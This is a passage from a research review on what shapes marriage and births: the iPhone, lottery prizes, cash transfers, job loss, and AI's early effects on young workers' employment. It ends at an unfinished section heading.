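From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only through the phone company AT&T. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, therefore compared counties where AT&T offered mobile broadband with counties where it barely did, weighting the counties to make them otherwise similar. They estimated that teenagers aged 15 to 19 had 4.5–8.0% fewer births where the iPhone was available, and women aged 20 to 24 had 3.2–6.6% fewer. Births to older women fell by less. They attribute 33–52% of the fall in the general fertility rate to the phone's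 spread. Surveys suggest that people with iPhones met less in person, had sex less often and watched more pornography.

The Great Recession took place during the same years, so the effect of job losses on births could be mistaken for that of the iPhone if counties with AT&T coverage were hit harder. Myers and Hooper repeated the analysis using the areas covered by Verizon and Sprint, which did not yet sell the iPhone, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that a general difference between well-connected and poorly connected places explains the result.

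A harder objection is that few people had the phone. In the blog post *My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026), an economics blogger calculates that only 5.5% of American adults owned an iPhone in 2010. If the phone affected only its owners, births would have fallen by only about 5.5% even if every owner had stopped having children, yet the estimate for teenagers goes up to 8%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because ownership was presumably higher in the counties AT&T covered and the 5.5% figure leaves out teenagers. But the blogger is right that the study's estimate requires large effects on people who didn't own the phone, perhaps because their friends went out less.

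The objection is weaker against the national figure than the blogger suggests. The post says the claim is that fertility fell by a third to a half, but the claimed effect is a third to a half of the *decline*, or 7–11% of births. Smartphones also became far more common after 2010. Extending the early local effects to the whole country is still a large step, much like estimating national effects from local trade shocks.

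Even if the estimate is right, the phone leaves 48–67% of the 22% decline unexplained, or 11–15 points. Lost work can explain some of the rest, but the timing fits poorly. Imports and robots had been removing factory jobs since the early 1990s, while the general fertility rate did not begin its long fall until 2007.

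## Income without work

When a factory closes, its workers lose their pay, their daily occupation and some of their standing in the town. A government can replace the pay much more easily than the other two, so it matters which loss affects marriage and births. Lottery prizes, Alaska's yearly dividend and trials of guaranteed income help isolate the effect of money. Prizes lead more single people to marry, but they add few births, and a prize won by a wife sometimes speeds up a divorce. There is less evidence on the effect of work itself. Husbands without full-time jobs divorce more often whatever the family's income, but the reasons they are out of work may matter more than the lack of work.

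### Lottery winners in Sweden

In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) followed about 77,000 Swedes who were aged 18 to 44 when they took part in one of three lotteries between 1986 and 2011. They compared only players whose prize size depended on chance, such as people who held the same number of tickets in the same draw, so winners of large and small prizes should otherwise be alike. They used government registers to find out who had married, divorced or had a child up to ten years later.

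About nine in ten of these players won nothing or less than 10,000 kronor. Fewer than 600 prizes were worth a million kronor or more, and the estimates depend heavily on them. A million kronor is about $140,000, or 5.6 times what a typical Swedish adult had to live on in a year.

A million kronor raised a single man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or 30%. The increase seems to have come mainly from men with below-average incomes. For single women, the estimated effect was small and not statistically significant. The difference between men and women wasn't significant either, so the study is only weak evidence that money raises men's chances of marrying more than women's.

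Married women who won a million kronor were 3.7 percentage points more likely to divorce within two years, which roughly doubled their risk. After ten years they were no more likely to have divorced than other women. Cesarini and colleagues think the money sped up the end of marriages that were already failing. The early increase came from women with low incomes, who may not have been able to afford to leave before.

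Men's prizes seemed to have the opposite effect. In the main analysis, winning a million kronor lowered a husband's chance of divorce within ten years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers give this result little weight because the reduction shrank to 0.8 points when they included winners up to age 64, and to 2.2 points when they left out the largest prizes.

Men who won a million kronor had 0.056 more children over the next ten years, a rise of 14%. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that 20–40% of the increase came from men spending more years married. Women also had slightly more children, but the increase was not statistically significant. The difference between men and women was largest among winners over 35, an age at which money can do less to extend a woman's fertile years than a man's.

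### Lottery winners in the United States

Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, used federal tax records to study more than 888,000 Americans who won at least $1,000 in a state lottery between 2000 and 2019, at ages 25 to 44. The records don't show which lottery someone played, so the researchers couldn't match players as closely as the Swedish team did and made three comparisons instead.

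Suppose the share of winners who are married rises by 11 percentage points after a $100,000 prize and by 8.5 points after a very small one. Some of the 2.5-point difference might arise because people who play for large prizes were more likely to marry anyway. To check, the researchers took people who would win six years later and treated them as if they had already won. If the share who are married already rises by 0.5 points more among future winners of large prizes than among future winners of small ones, the effect of the money is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 points.

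Winning a $100,000 lottery prize made single people 2.7 percentage points more likely to be married a year later, an increase about equal to the share who would otherwise have married in a year. The effect was 3.0 points for women and 2.4 for men. Prizes under $50,000 made no clear difference. Prizes of $250,000 to $500,000 raised the likelihood by 8.8 points, and larger prizes did not raise it further. Most of the new couples had not previously lived at the same address.

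After five years the gain had shrunk to 1.2 points. About half of the decline came from new marriages that ended, and the other half came from couples who would have married within a few years anyway.

Cesarini and colleagues put both studies on the same scale. The table gives the percentage-point effect of $100,000 on the share of winners who were married five years later.

| Winners | Sweden, men | Sweden, women | United States, men | United States, women |
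|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single before the win | +3.5 | +0.3 (not significant) | +1.5 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Married before the win | +3.2 | −1.9 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) | −1.6 |

The two teams disagree about what the differences mean. Bulman and colleagues find that American men and women responded alike, and they attribute the contrast with Sweden to law and social norms. The table understates American women's response because their early gains had faded faster by the year it shows. Cesarini and colleagues point out that in both countries prizes won by wives did more to end marriages than prizes won by husbands, and that neither study is precise enough to show that the gap is larger in Sweden.

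Divorce law seems to matter. In American states where a court may divide a lottery prize unequally, married winners were 1.6 percentage points less likely to still be married after five years. In states that split it in half, divorce did not rise. Swedish law also prescribes an equal split, but Cesarini and colleagues found that divorced spouses' wealth doesn't even out in practice. A winner who can expect to keep most of the prize has more to gain by leaving.

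### Marriage without a change in wages

These results bear on the argument between Becker and Wilson. A lottery prize does not change what either partner can earn, so Becker's gain from specialisation stays about the same, yet marriages increased. That favours explanations based on security. Cesarini and colleagues cite the sociologist Valerie Oppenheimer, who argued in 1988 that couples wait to marry until the man's economic prospects are clear. If so, a windfall would do most to help poor men marry, as it did in Sweden.

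Becker's reasoning may still explain what happens to women. In Shenhav's American data, higher pay for women relative to men reduced marriage, while lottery prizes won by women increased it at first. Bulman and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that higher pay raises the opportunity cost of marriage and a prize does not. Losing work is therefore different for women from losing income, and a transfer would replace only the income.

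### Few additional births

In the United States, a $100,000 lottery prize raised the share of childless winners who had a baby the next year by 0.9 percentage points, from about 4.5%. Total births over five years did not change, and the margin of error rules out a rise of more than one child per 100 winners. Only prizes above $1 million increased family size, by about 0.07 children, and that result is marginally statistically significant.

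More than half of the early births came with a new marriage. New parents in the comparison group were four times as likely to work or study afterwards as to do neither, but most of the parents who had these early births did neither. The money let many of them stay home with a small child.

Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in Taiwan, where a prize of NT$5 million (roughly $160,000) added 0.06 children per winner. Most were first children, and about 29% of the increase came through marriage. Cesarini and colleagues combined the Swedish and American results with an earlier version of the Taiwanese ones and found that $100,000 added about 0.0095 children per winner within five years. At that rate, it takes more than $10 million in prizes for one additional birth.

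### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982 Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue. The amount varies from year to year but is usually between $1,000 and $2,000. *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility* (Cowan and Douds, 2022) found that births rose in the two years after a larger payment, most of all among poorer residents. Singh and colleagues found a similar rise in conceptions and births among people in North Carolina who received a share of casino profits.

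The Alaskan result doesn't show that families end up larger, because a large dividend could simply bring births forward, as lottery prizes did in the United States. Besides adding to income, the dividend lowers the cost of having a child, since children receive it too. At $1,500 a year, a baby brings its parents $27,000 over 18 years. Lottery prizes don't depend on having children, and this difference may be why births respond to such small sums in Alaska.

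Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend has given residents a little extra money for more than four decades, but it has not replaced wages. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* reports that the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

### Guaranteed-income trials

OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, ran the largest recent American trial. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people and $50 a month to 2,000 others. All were adults under about 40 with low or moderate incomes, in Texas and Illinois. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on the stability of households and little change in who made decisions or did the housework. Other members of the household earned about $1,700 a year less, and partners were less likely to win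 a promotion or move to a better job.

The results on relationship quality are unreliable because they reversed between versions of the same analysis. An earlier version of the paper, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers*, reported that recipients trusted their partners less and were less likely to be happy with them. The later version reports signs of more trust and better relationships.

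*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that the payments had no effect on childbearing, pregnancy or contraception. Parents spent more on their children. Parents' stress and mental distress eased in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second.

The trial's finding of no effect on marriage or births is consistent with the lottery studies. The payments totaled $36,000 over three years. By the American estimates, a prize of that size would lead to at most one more marriage per 100 single recipients, and a trial of 3,000 people can't distinguish such a small difference from chance. The results do make a large effect unlikely, at least when people know the payments will end.

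### The dispute over the negative income tax

In the 1970s the United States tested a negative income tax, which guarantees each family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. With a guarantee of $3,800 a year and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, a family that earned $4,000 received $1,800, and payments stopped once earnings reached $7,600. The largest experiment enrolled about 4,800 low-income families in Seattle and Denver, and most of the payments ran for three or five years.

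The sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported in 1977 and 1978 that couples who received the payments broke up more often than couples in the control group. Later estimates of the increase were roughly 40–60% among Black and white couples. The finding did lasting damage to support for a guaranteed income. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had pushed for a similar plan in the Nixon administration, said publicly that he had been wrong.

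Hannan, Tuma and Groeneveld explained the result by two opposing effects. Extra income eases the strain on a marriage, but a wife who knows she would receive her own payments after a separation depends less on her husband. They argued that the second effect is stronger when the guarantee is modest, and that the two cancel out when it is generous. This fitted an odd pattern in the data, in which breakups rose most under the least generous plans and hardly at all under the most generous.

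One difficulty is that a mother in the control group could already claim welfare if she separated, and the lowest guarantee was worth little more than welfare. The researchers suggested that the experimental payments carried less stigma and involved less trouble, which is possible, but the experiment did not test it.

In 1990 the economists Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data and concluded that the negative income tax had not increased breakups. They concentrated on couples with children because a national programme would mainly serve them. They also separated the effect of cash from that of the job counselling and subsidised training that the experiment offered to many of the same families. If breakups rose only among couples offered both cash and training, the average for everyone who received cash would still show a rise, even if cash alone had no effect. Hannan and Tuma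 defended their finding in the same issue of the *American Journal of Sociology*, and Cain and Wissoker replied.

The two sides never agreed, and the data can't show which was right. The experiment spread its families across 11 payment plans and several training offers, so each combination contained few couples and even fewer separations. Because the result depends on which couples are counted and how they are grouped, it is not a sound basis for saying that a guaranteed income breaks up marriages. The economist Evelyn Forget studied a Canadian experiment from the same decade that was open to a whole town, and she found no rise in family breakup.

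The original finding still has some support, since Swedish wives with low incomes also left their marriages sooner when they had money of their own. Independent income most likely brings forward some separations, but the effect of ordinary-sized payments is probably much smaller than 40–60%.

The American experiments did not show clearly whether the payments affected births. Families receiving them had fewer births at one site, births did not change at another, and results were mixed at a third.

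### Marienthal

The classic study of what people lose besides pay when they lose their jobs comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna whose textile factory closed in 1929–30. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team there in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. The team visited families, collected diaries of how people spent the day, and counted how often passers-by stopped on the main street.

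The villagers did less even though they had more free time. Library loans fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging for them. Men walked slowly, stopped often, and could barely say how they had spent their time. Women were busier because they still had a household to run. Small quarrels became more common in good marriages, and marriages that were already troubled got worse.

Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact beyond the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. The Marienthal study can't show that losing these things caused the harm, because the villagers were also very poor. Families who had kept up their spirits had about 34 schillings a month per adult, and those who had become apathetic had about 19.

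### Husbands without jobs

Later research better separates the effects of income and work. The sociologist Alexandra Killewald, in *Money, Work, and Marital Stability* (2016), followed more than 6,000 American couples between 1968 and 2013. Neither the couple's total income nor the wife's ability to support herself predicted divorce, but among couples who married after 1975, the husband's lack of full-time work did. The chance of divorce in the next year was 2.5% if he worked full-time and 3.3% if he did not. At those rates, about 22% and 29% of marriages would end within ten years.

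This is the most direct evidence that a job matters beyond its pay, but it is a correlation. A man may be out of work because he drinks, is depressed or is hard to live with, and any of these could also end his marriage.

The economists Kerwin Charles and Melvin Stephens found in *Job Displacement, Disability, and Divorce* (2004) that divorce became more likely after a spouse lost a job but not after a spouse became disabled, though both events cost the family about as much in the long run. So lost income could not be the main reason for the increase. Divorce also became more likely only after layoffs, not after plant closures. Charles and Stephens suggest that people learn something about their spouse from a layoff.

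If they are right, a man whose whole trade disappears should face less risk of divorce than a man who alone loses his job, since nobody can see the loss as a personal failing. This fits the Finnish results, in which plant closures had little effect on separations. But workers usually find another job after a closure. Neither study followed men who stayed out of work for years on a secure income, as the young men who left both work and school after the trade shocks might do.

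The evidence on single men is mixed. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of never-married American women said a steady job was very important in a partner, compared with 46% of never-married men. The question didn't separate the job itself from the pay. Data on Danish textile workers hint that pay isn't all that matters. The men made up their lost earnings, but single men married less in one version of the analysis.

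In the American lottery results, by contrast, winning money had the largest effect on marriage among single people who had no wages before the win. A $100,000 prize made them 4.8 percentage points more likely to be married a year later and 3.9 points more likely after five years, though the later figure is only marginally significant. The group includes both men and women, however, and some of them were probably students or self-employed.

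### Transfers in place of wages

Almost no one in these studies lived on transfers instead of a wage. A $100,000 prize, spread over 20 years at 2% interest, gives about $6,100 a year. Replacing a $40,000 salary for that long would take about $650,000, and only about 2,000 of the 888,000 American winners received more than $500,000. Swedish winners cut back their work only modestly. Because these people had prize money as well as work, the effect of a prize on them can't be used directly to predict what happens when a payment replaces the wages from a lost job.

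The opportunity-cost argument predicts more births if a transfer fully replaces a woman's lost pay, as benefits largely did for the Danish textile workers. The American winners who used their prizes to stay at home with a baby also fit this prediction. Replacing a man's lost wage should leave births roughly unchanged, unless women also want a husband with a job.

Another limit is that the trials are short. Three years of payments may not persuade anyone to marry, and that is too little time to tell whether people are having more children or just having them earlier. People who know the money will stop also have good reason to keep their jobs. Alaska's dividend has no end date, but it is too small to live on.

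The most serious limit of the Swedish lottery data is that the people around the winners still worked for a living. As in the resource booms, a gain that everyone shares may not increase marriage if a man's chance of marrying depends on his rank among other men. Cesarini and colleagues therefore regard their estimates for births as an upper limit on the effect of a general rise in wealth. If couples instead wait until they have enough to live on, a payment to everyone should increase marriage. The Swedish data can't show which explanation is right.

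The stigma of not working could also weaken if fewer people worked. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days and incomes changed little, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. Unemployed men might likewise suffer less from having no job, and lose less of their appeal as husbands, in a town where few people work.

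## Which workers AI has displaced so far

Imports and robots mainly hurt men in factory towns. So far, AI seems to have affected people in their early twenties looking for a first office job, while total employment has barely changed. On average, women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI has changed marriages, births or plans for children. Until someone does, the best way to estimate its effects on families is to compare the people now losing out with the workers in earlier studies.

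### Replacement and assistance

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. Researchers usually calculate it from O\*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) used AI models to estimate what percentage of each task a given generation of AI could do, then averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the tasks that matter most in the job.

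Suppose a clerk has three tasks. AI could do 90% of answering routine queries (weight 5), 50% of handling complaints (weight 3) and 10% of training new staff (weight 2). The clerk's exposure is the weighted average, (5 × 90 + 3 × 50 + 2 × 10) ÷ 10 = 62%. Exposure rises as AI improves. Dominski and Lee's estimate for customer service representatives goes from about 50% with early chatbots to over 80% with models that can reason.

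These scores describe what AI could do, which may be far more than firms use it for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index based on what people ask Claude to do. By that measure, AI can automate only about 5% of a medical records technician's tasks, according to Dodini and Smith in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*.

High exposure can mean that AI replaces people or that it assists them, and Anthropic's index separates the two. An employee who pastes in a customer's complaint and sends whatever reply Claude writes has had part of her work replaced, while one who writes the reply herself and asks Claude to check it has been assisted.

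AI that assists workers can still eliminate jobs. If it lets translators work twice as fast and customers order 50% more translation, firms need only 1.5 ÷ 2 = 75% as many translators. If orders triple, firms need 50% more translators.

### Fewer first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. The August 2026 edition follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

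Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in this age group is therefore 19% lower in the exposed occupations than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

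Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with little exposure. Most of the people affected are therefore those who would otherwise have been hired, rather than those who lost a job.

One possible reason is that AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks, which is most of what beginners have to offer, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on taught knowledge, but the link is no longer significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation.

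In jobs where people used Claude more to automate tasks, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in such use. Using Claude for assistance made no clear difference to employment in that age group, but was associated with about 2% higher employment among workers aged 41 to 49. Base pay changed little in jobs exposed to AI, though the pay records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares.

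### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns as early signs and do not claim that AI caused all of them. The main difficulty is accounting for education. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates shrinks it to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. The smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, but if AI replaces the knowledge that degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

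Exposed occupations had also done unusually well during the pandemic. Employment of young people in these occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. The end of the boom can explain about 13 points of that fall. The other 17 came after relative employment had returned to its earlier level in late 2022.

Remote work is another possible explanation, since firms may be less willing to train beginners they rarely see. Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and jobs in data from online profiles and job adverts, but hardly changed it in the payroll data.

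The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, which is national. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the survey, which could be due to chance, and 13.2 points in the payroll data. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs grew in the survey. Part of the difference between the two sources may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey. Even so, the 19% shortfall is not a reliable figure for the whole country.

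### Little effect on total employment

Total employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their job losses hardly affect the total.

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses the government's monthly household survey to track workers aged 20 to 24. The share of them in the third of occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Even if everyone behind that decline had become unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Atkinson and Yamco found that the decline came from young people who entered the labour force without finding a job, and they saw no rise in layoffs.

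The effect on job adverts is larger but still modest. Dodini and Smith, also at the Dallas Fed, compared occupations within the same industries in Texas. By early 2025, adverts had fallen about 8% more in occupations where AI could automate 10 percentage points more of the tasks. They estimate that AI reduced the total number of online job adverts in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Fewer than half of these adverts ask for more than two years' experience, so the cuts hurt beginners most.

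AI's effect on workers can be small nationally but large for one group. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the increase in young workers' unemployment rate to changes in demand for labor linked to AI. The share of young people with jobs still rose, because a larger share were working or looking for work.

### Call centres

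Chatbots can now do part of the work of call centre employees. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts the number of call centre jobs worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls since at least 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reach technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay is 7–13% higher. A century ago, many telephone operators also ended up in worse jobs. Revelio Labs cites the International Labour Organization, which found that the office jobs most exposed to automation in poorer countries are often the ones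 through which women and young people enter steady work.

The decline has not reached every country. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the outsourcing industry in the Philippines is still growing. That industry includes much besides call centres and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. But there too, the concern is a lack of openings for beginners.

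### Comparison with imports and robots

| | Chinese imports | Industrial robots | AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 60% of the US shock fell on men's jobs | Mostly men's jobs | Women's jobs more exposed on average |
| Education | Mostly people without degrees | Mostly people without degrees | People with and without degrees |
| Age | Workers of all ages | Workers of all ages | Mainly the early twenties |
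| Place in the US | Factory towns | Towns that make cars or electronics | Every region, most in the West and Northeast |
| Main change | Lost jobs and lower pay | Lost jobs before 2007, then lower pay for men | Fewer people hired, little change in pay |

The evidence on whether AI has displaced more women or men is less settled than the table suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women work in occupations more exposed to AI than men do at every age, and that employment fell more steeply among young women than among young men. Dominski and Lee compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later and found that employment losses linked to AI exposure were larger among men.

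Both findings can be true because the two studies measure different things. The first compares the average change among women and men, so its result also reflects that more women are in exposed jobs. The second measures how much work people lose for a given rise in exposure. Suppose women's jobs are 60% exposed and women lose 2% of employment for every 10 points of exposure, while men's jobs are 40% exposed and men lose 2.5%. Men lose more for each point, but employment falls by 12% among women and 10% among men.

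A degree has given beginners little protection. In occupations where most workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, and a job's exposure to AI made less difference. In occupations where few workers have one, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. In these occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs also affected workers up to age 30, so experience may protect people without degrees less.

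In Sweden, graduates whose industries added robots had more stable marriages. Matysiak and colleagues ended that study in 2017, partly because newer technologies may affect different social groups. If AI mainly harms graduates at the start of their careers, the pattern by education could reverse.

The age of the workers affected may matter most for births. Most studies of women's job loss follow established workers, who have savings, a work history and often a partner. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job is more like the American women who faced high unemployment in their early twenties, who were more likely to be childless at 40.

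Since November 2022, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. The declines have been largest in the states where people use Claude most. Researchers could use these differences to compare marriages and births between places, as they did in studies of robots.

### No direct evidence on families

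It is early to expect such a study. Women who gave birth in 2025 mostly conceived between spring 2024 and spring 2025, when the shortfall in young people's jobs was smaller than it is now. The women most affected are also in their early twenties, when births are a little over half as common as in the early thirties.

Any effect on births so far would probably be too small to see in national figures. By Currie and Schwandt's estimate, if the unemployment rate were 0.1 percentage points higher throughout women's early twenties, there would be about 1.4 fewer conceptions per 1,000 women by age 40, out of roughly 1,900. That could understate AI's effect, because the extra unemployment would be almost entirely among young people.

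Many young people are worried about AI, but the surveys do not link this worry to their family plans. In June 2026, 55% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, only 3% said they had lost a job to AI, though 24% knew someone who had been affected (Talev, *Youth poll*, 2026).

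In *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation*, Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026) studied how fear of being replaced by AI affects people's motivation, plans to quit and mental well-being in Japan. Caixin's *How AI Is Squeezing Young People's Family Plans* (2025) is a commentary that starts from a study of hiring at nearly 285,000 American companies. That study used résumés and job adverts, which can't show whether anyone put off marrying or having a child.

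*Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities* (Kearney, Wilson and Barson, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 8,000 American adults, who saw descriptions of lives that differed at random in features such as career, money, relationship and children. Never-married, childless people aged 25 to 34 thought that a fulfilling career, ample money or owning a home would add much more to their satisfaction with life than children would. Most wanted to marry but felt no urgency. None of the main findings concerns AI, but people with these priorities might well postpone a family if their career never got started. The same method could test this by varying whether the described career is at risk from AI.

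### How AI might affect births

*Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes several ways AI could widen differences in who has children. It is an essay about existing research and has no new estimates.

AI replaces some workers, makes others more productive and creates new kinds of work. Adserà expects highly educated people to gain most, while the less educated face more insecure work and have children later or not at all. Earlier technology had already reduced work and pay for women with a medium level of education in some clerical jobs. Payroll data fit Adserà's forecast poorly for young people, because many beginners in jobs exposed to AI, such as software developers, are graduates. The forecast may hold better later in life, since employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs has mostly kept growing.

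AI could also change women's pay relative to men's. Adserà cites International Monetary Fund research which found that women and graduates are more likely to have jobs highly exposed to AI, but that AI assists people in many of those jobs. Women could therefore gain or lose compared with men. The studies of imports suggest that these two outcomes would have opposite effects on marriage, so women's greater exposure alone doesn't show whether marriage would rise or fall.

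People who keep their jobs may work longer hours with AI, because they get more done in each hour and because employers can use it to monitor them. That would leave them less time for a family. AI could also take over work at home. In a survey that Adserà describes, 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain estimated that machines could do 39% of unpaid domestic work within a decade. The figure was 44% for housework but only 28% for care, so parents of small children might get less help with care, the work they most need help with.

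Outside the labour market, Adserà discusses fertility treatment, dating apps that match people with similar education, and social media that shapes ideas about parenthood. The point about social media is close to the argument that smartphones reduced births.

### Working from home

People can often do AI-exposed office jobs from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that only two occupations in the least exposed fifth were suited to remote work. If AI eliminates jobs that people can do from home, some will have to take work that is harder to combine with raising children, even if it pays as well.

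Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Work from Home and Fertility*, used three methods to study whether home working affects births. The first was a survey of people in 38 countries about the children they had and planned to have. Couples who both worked from home at least one day a week had and planned a total of 0.32 more children per woman than couples where neither did, after adjusting for differences such as age and employment. In the United States the difference was 0.47. But parents may look for jobs that let them stay at home, so the gap could exist even if home working had no effect on births.

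The researchers then asked American workers how permanently gaining or losing the option to work from home would change the number of children they planned to have. Women aged 20 to 39 who could not work from home said they would plan 0.15 more children if they gained the option, and those who already could said they would plan 0.10 fewer if they lost it. The question was hypothetical, and people often have fewer children than they plan.

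The third method relies least on people's own choices because it uses the spread of home working after the pandemic, which women already settled in an occupation could not have foreseen. Among women aged 25 to 40 in 2019, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of job adverts in their occupation and state that offered home working went with a 4.5% higher birth rate. If home working caused the difference, its lasting increase since the pandemic added 68,000 American births in 2024, about 2% of the total. But home working spread mainly in graduate jobs, and graduates' birth rates may have changed for other reasons in those years.

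In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Work from Home and Fertility*, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026) attributed a much larger number of births to home working, 291,000 a year. That estimate covers all home working, including what existed before the pandemic, and it relies on the survey comparison between couples, so the newer figure is safer.

Losing a job can raise or lower births depending on whether the job could be done from home. In the earlier example of the opportunity cost of children, a woman whose partner earned $40,000 had slightly more children when her own pay fell from $30,000 to $20,000, because she gave up less pay to care for each child. Now suppose she can do the $30,000 job from home, so that a child takes up 20% of her working time instead of 30%. The formula then gives 2.33 children. If AI eliminates that job and she takes an on-site job for $20,000, the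 formula gives 2.00, so the same pay cut now lowers births. The real effect is probably smaller, because women in the survey planned only 0.10 fewer children if they could no longer work from home.

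## What the evidence implies for broad AI displacement

Chinese imports and industrial robots affected some towns much more than others, whereas AI could displace workers almost everywhere at once. The import estimates suggest that marriage and births would fall if most of the lost jobs were men's, and that marriage might rise if most were women's. But those estimates compare places within one country, so they leave out nationwide effects, which could matter more. In East Germany after 1989, for example, the birth rate more than halved, even though women in the worst-hit industries had slightly more children than other women.

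### The import estimates applied to AI

Autor and colleagues estimate that a unit shock (one more point of import penetration) lowered the share of young women who were married by 3.57 points when it hit men's industries and raised it by 2.03 points when it hit women's. A unit shock that falls 60% on men's jobs, as the Chinese import shock did, changes the share by 0.6 × (−3.57) + 0.4 × 2.03 = −1.3 points. The table repeats the calculation for other splits and for births.

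| Share of the shock on men's jobs | Women who are married (points) | Births per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| 50% | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 30% | +0.35 | 0.0 |
| 20% | +0.9 | +0.7 |

The sign changes at about 36% for marriage and 30% for births. Both turning points are very uncertain. The margin of error on the estimates for women's industries alone gives a range of 21% to 47% for marriage and 6% to 44% for births. The method also overshoots slightly for imports, compared with the direct estimates for an overall shock of −0.95 points and −1.5 births.

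AI has no equivalent of import penetration, so a forecast would have to restate the estimates in terms of lost jobs. A unit import shock to either sex's industries removed about 2.6% of young adults of that sex from factory work. Marriage therefore fell by about 1.4 points for each 1% of young men who lost factory work, and rose by about 0.8 points for each 1% of young women who did. On these estimates, if AI put 3% of young men and 7% of young women out of work, the married share would rise by about 1.4 points. But imports removed only 2.7% of young women from factory work over 24 years, so this calculation extrapolates far beyond the data.

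It also assumes that men would do as well as they did when women's factories closed. A unit shock to women's industries widened the gap between men's and women's employment by 2.2 percentage points and the gap in median pay by $2,400 a year. When a woman lost her job in a clothing factory, the prospects of the men around her improved relative to hers. If AI eliminates her office job and also weakens the prospects of the men she might marry, the estimate for women's industries no longer applies. The table therefore illustrates how much the split of job losses between men and women matters, but it is a poor guide to the size of any effect.

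### What comparing places leaves out

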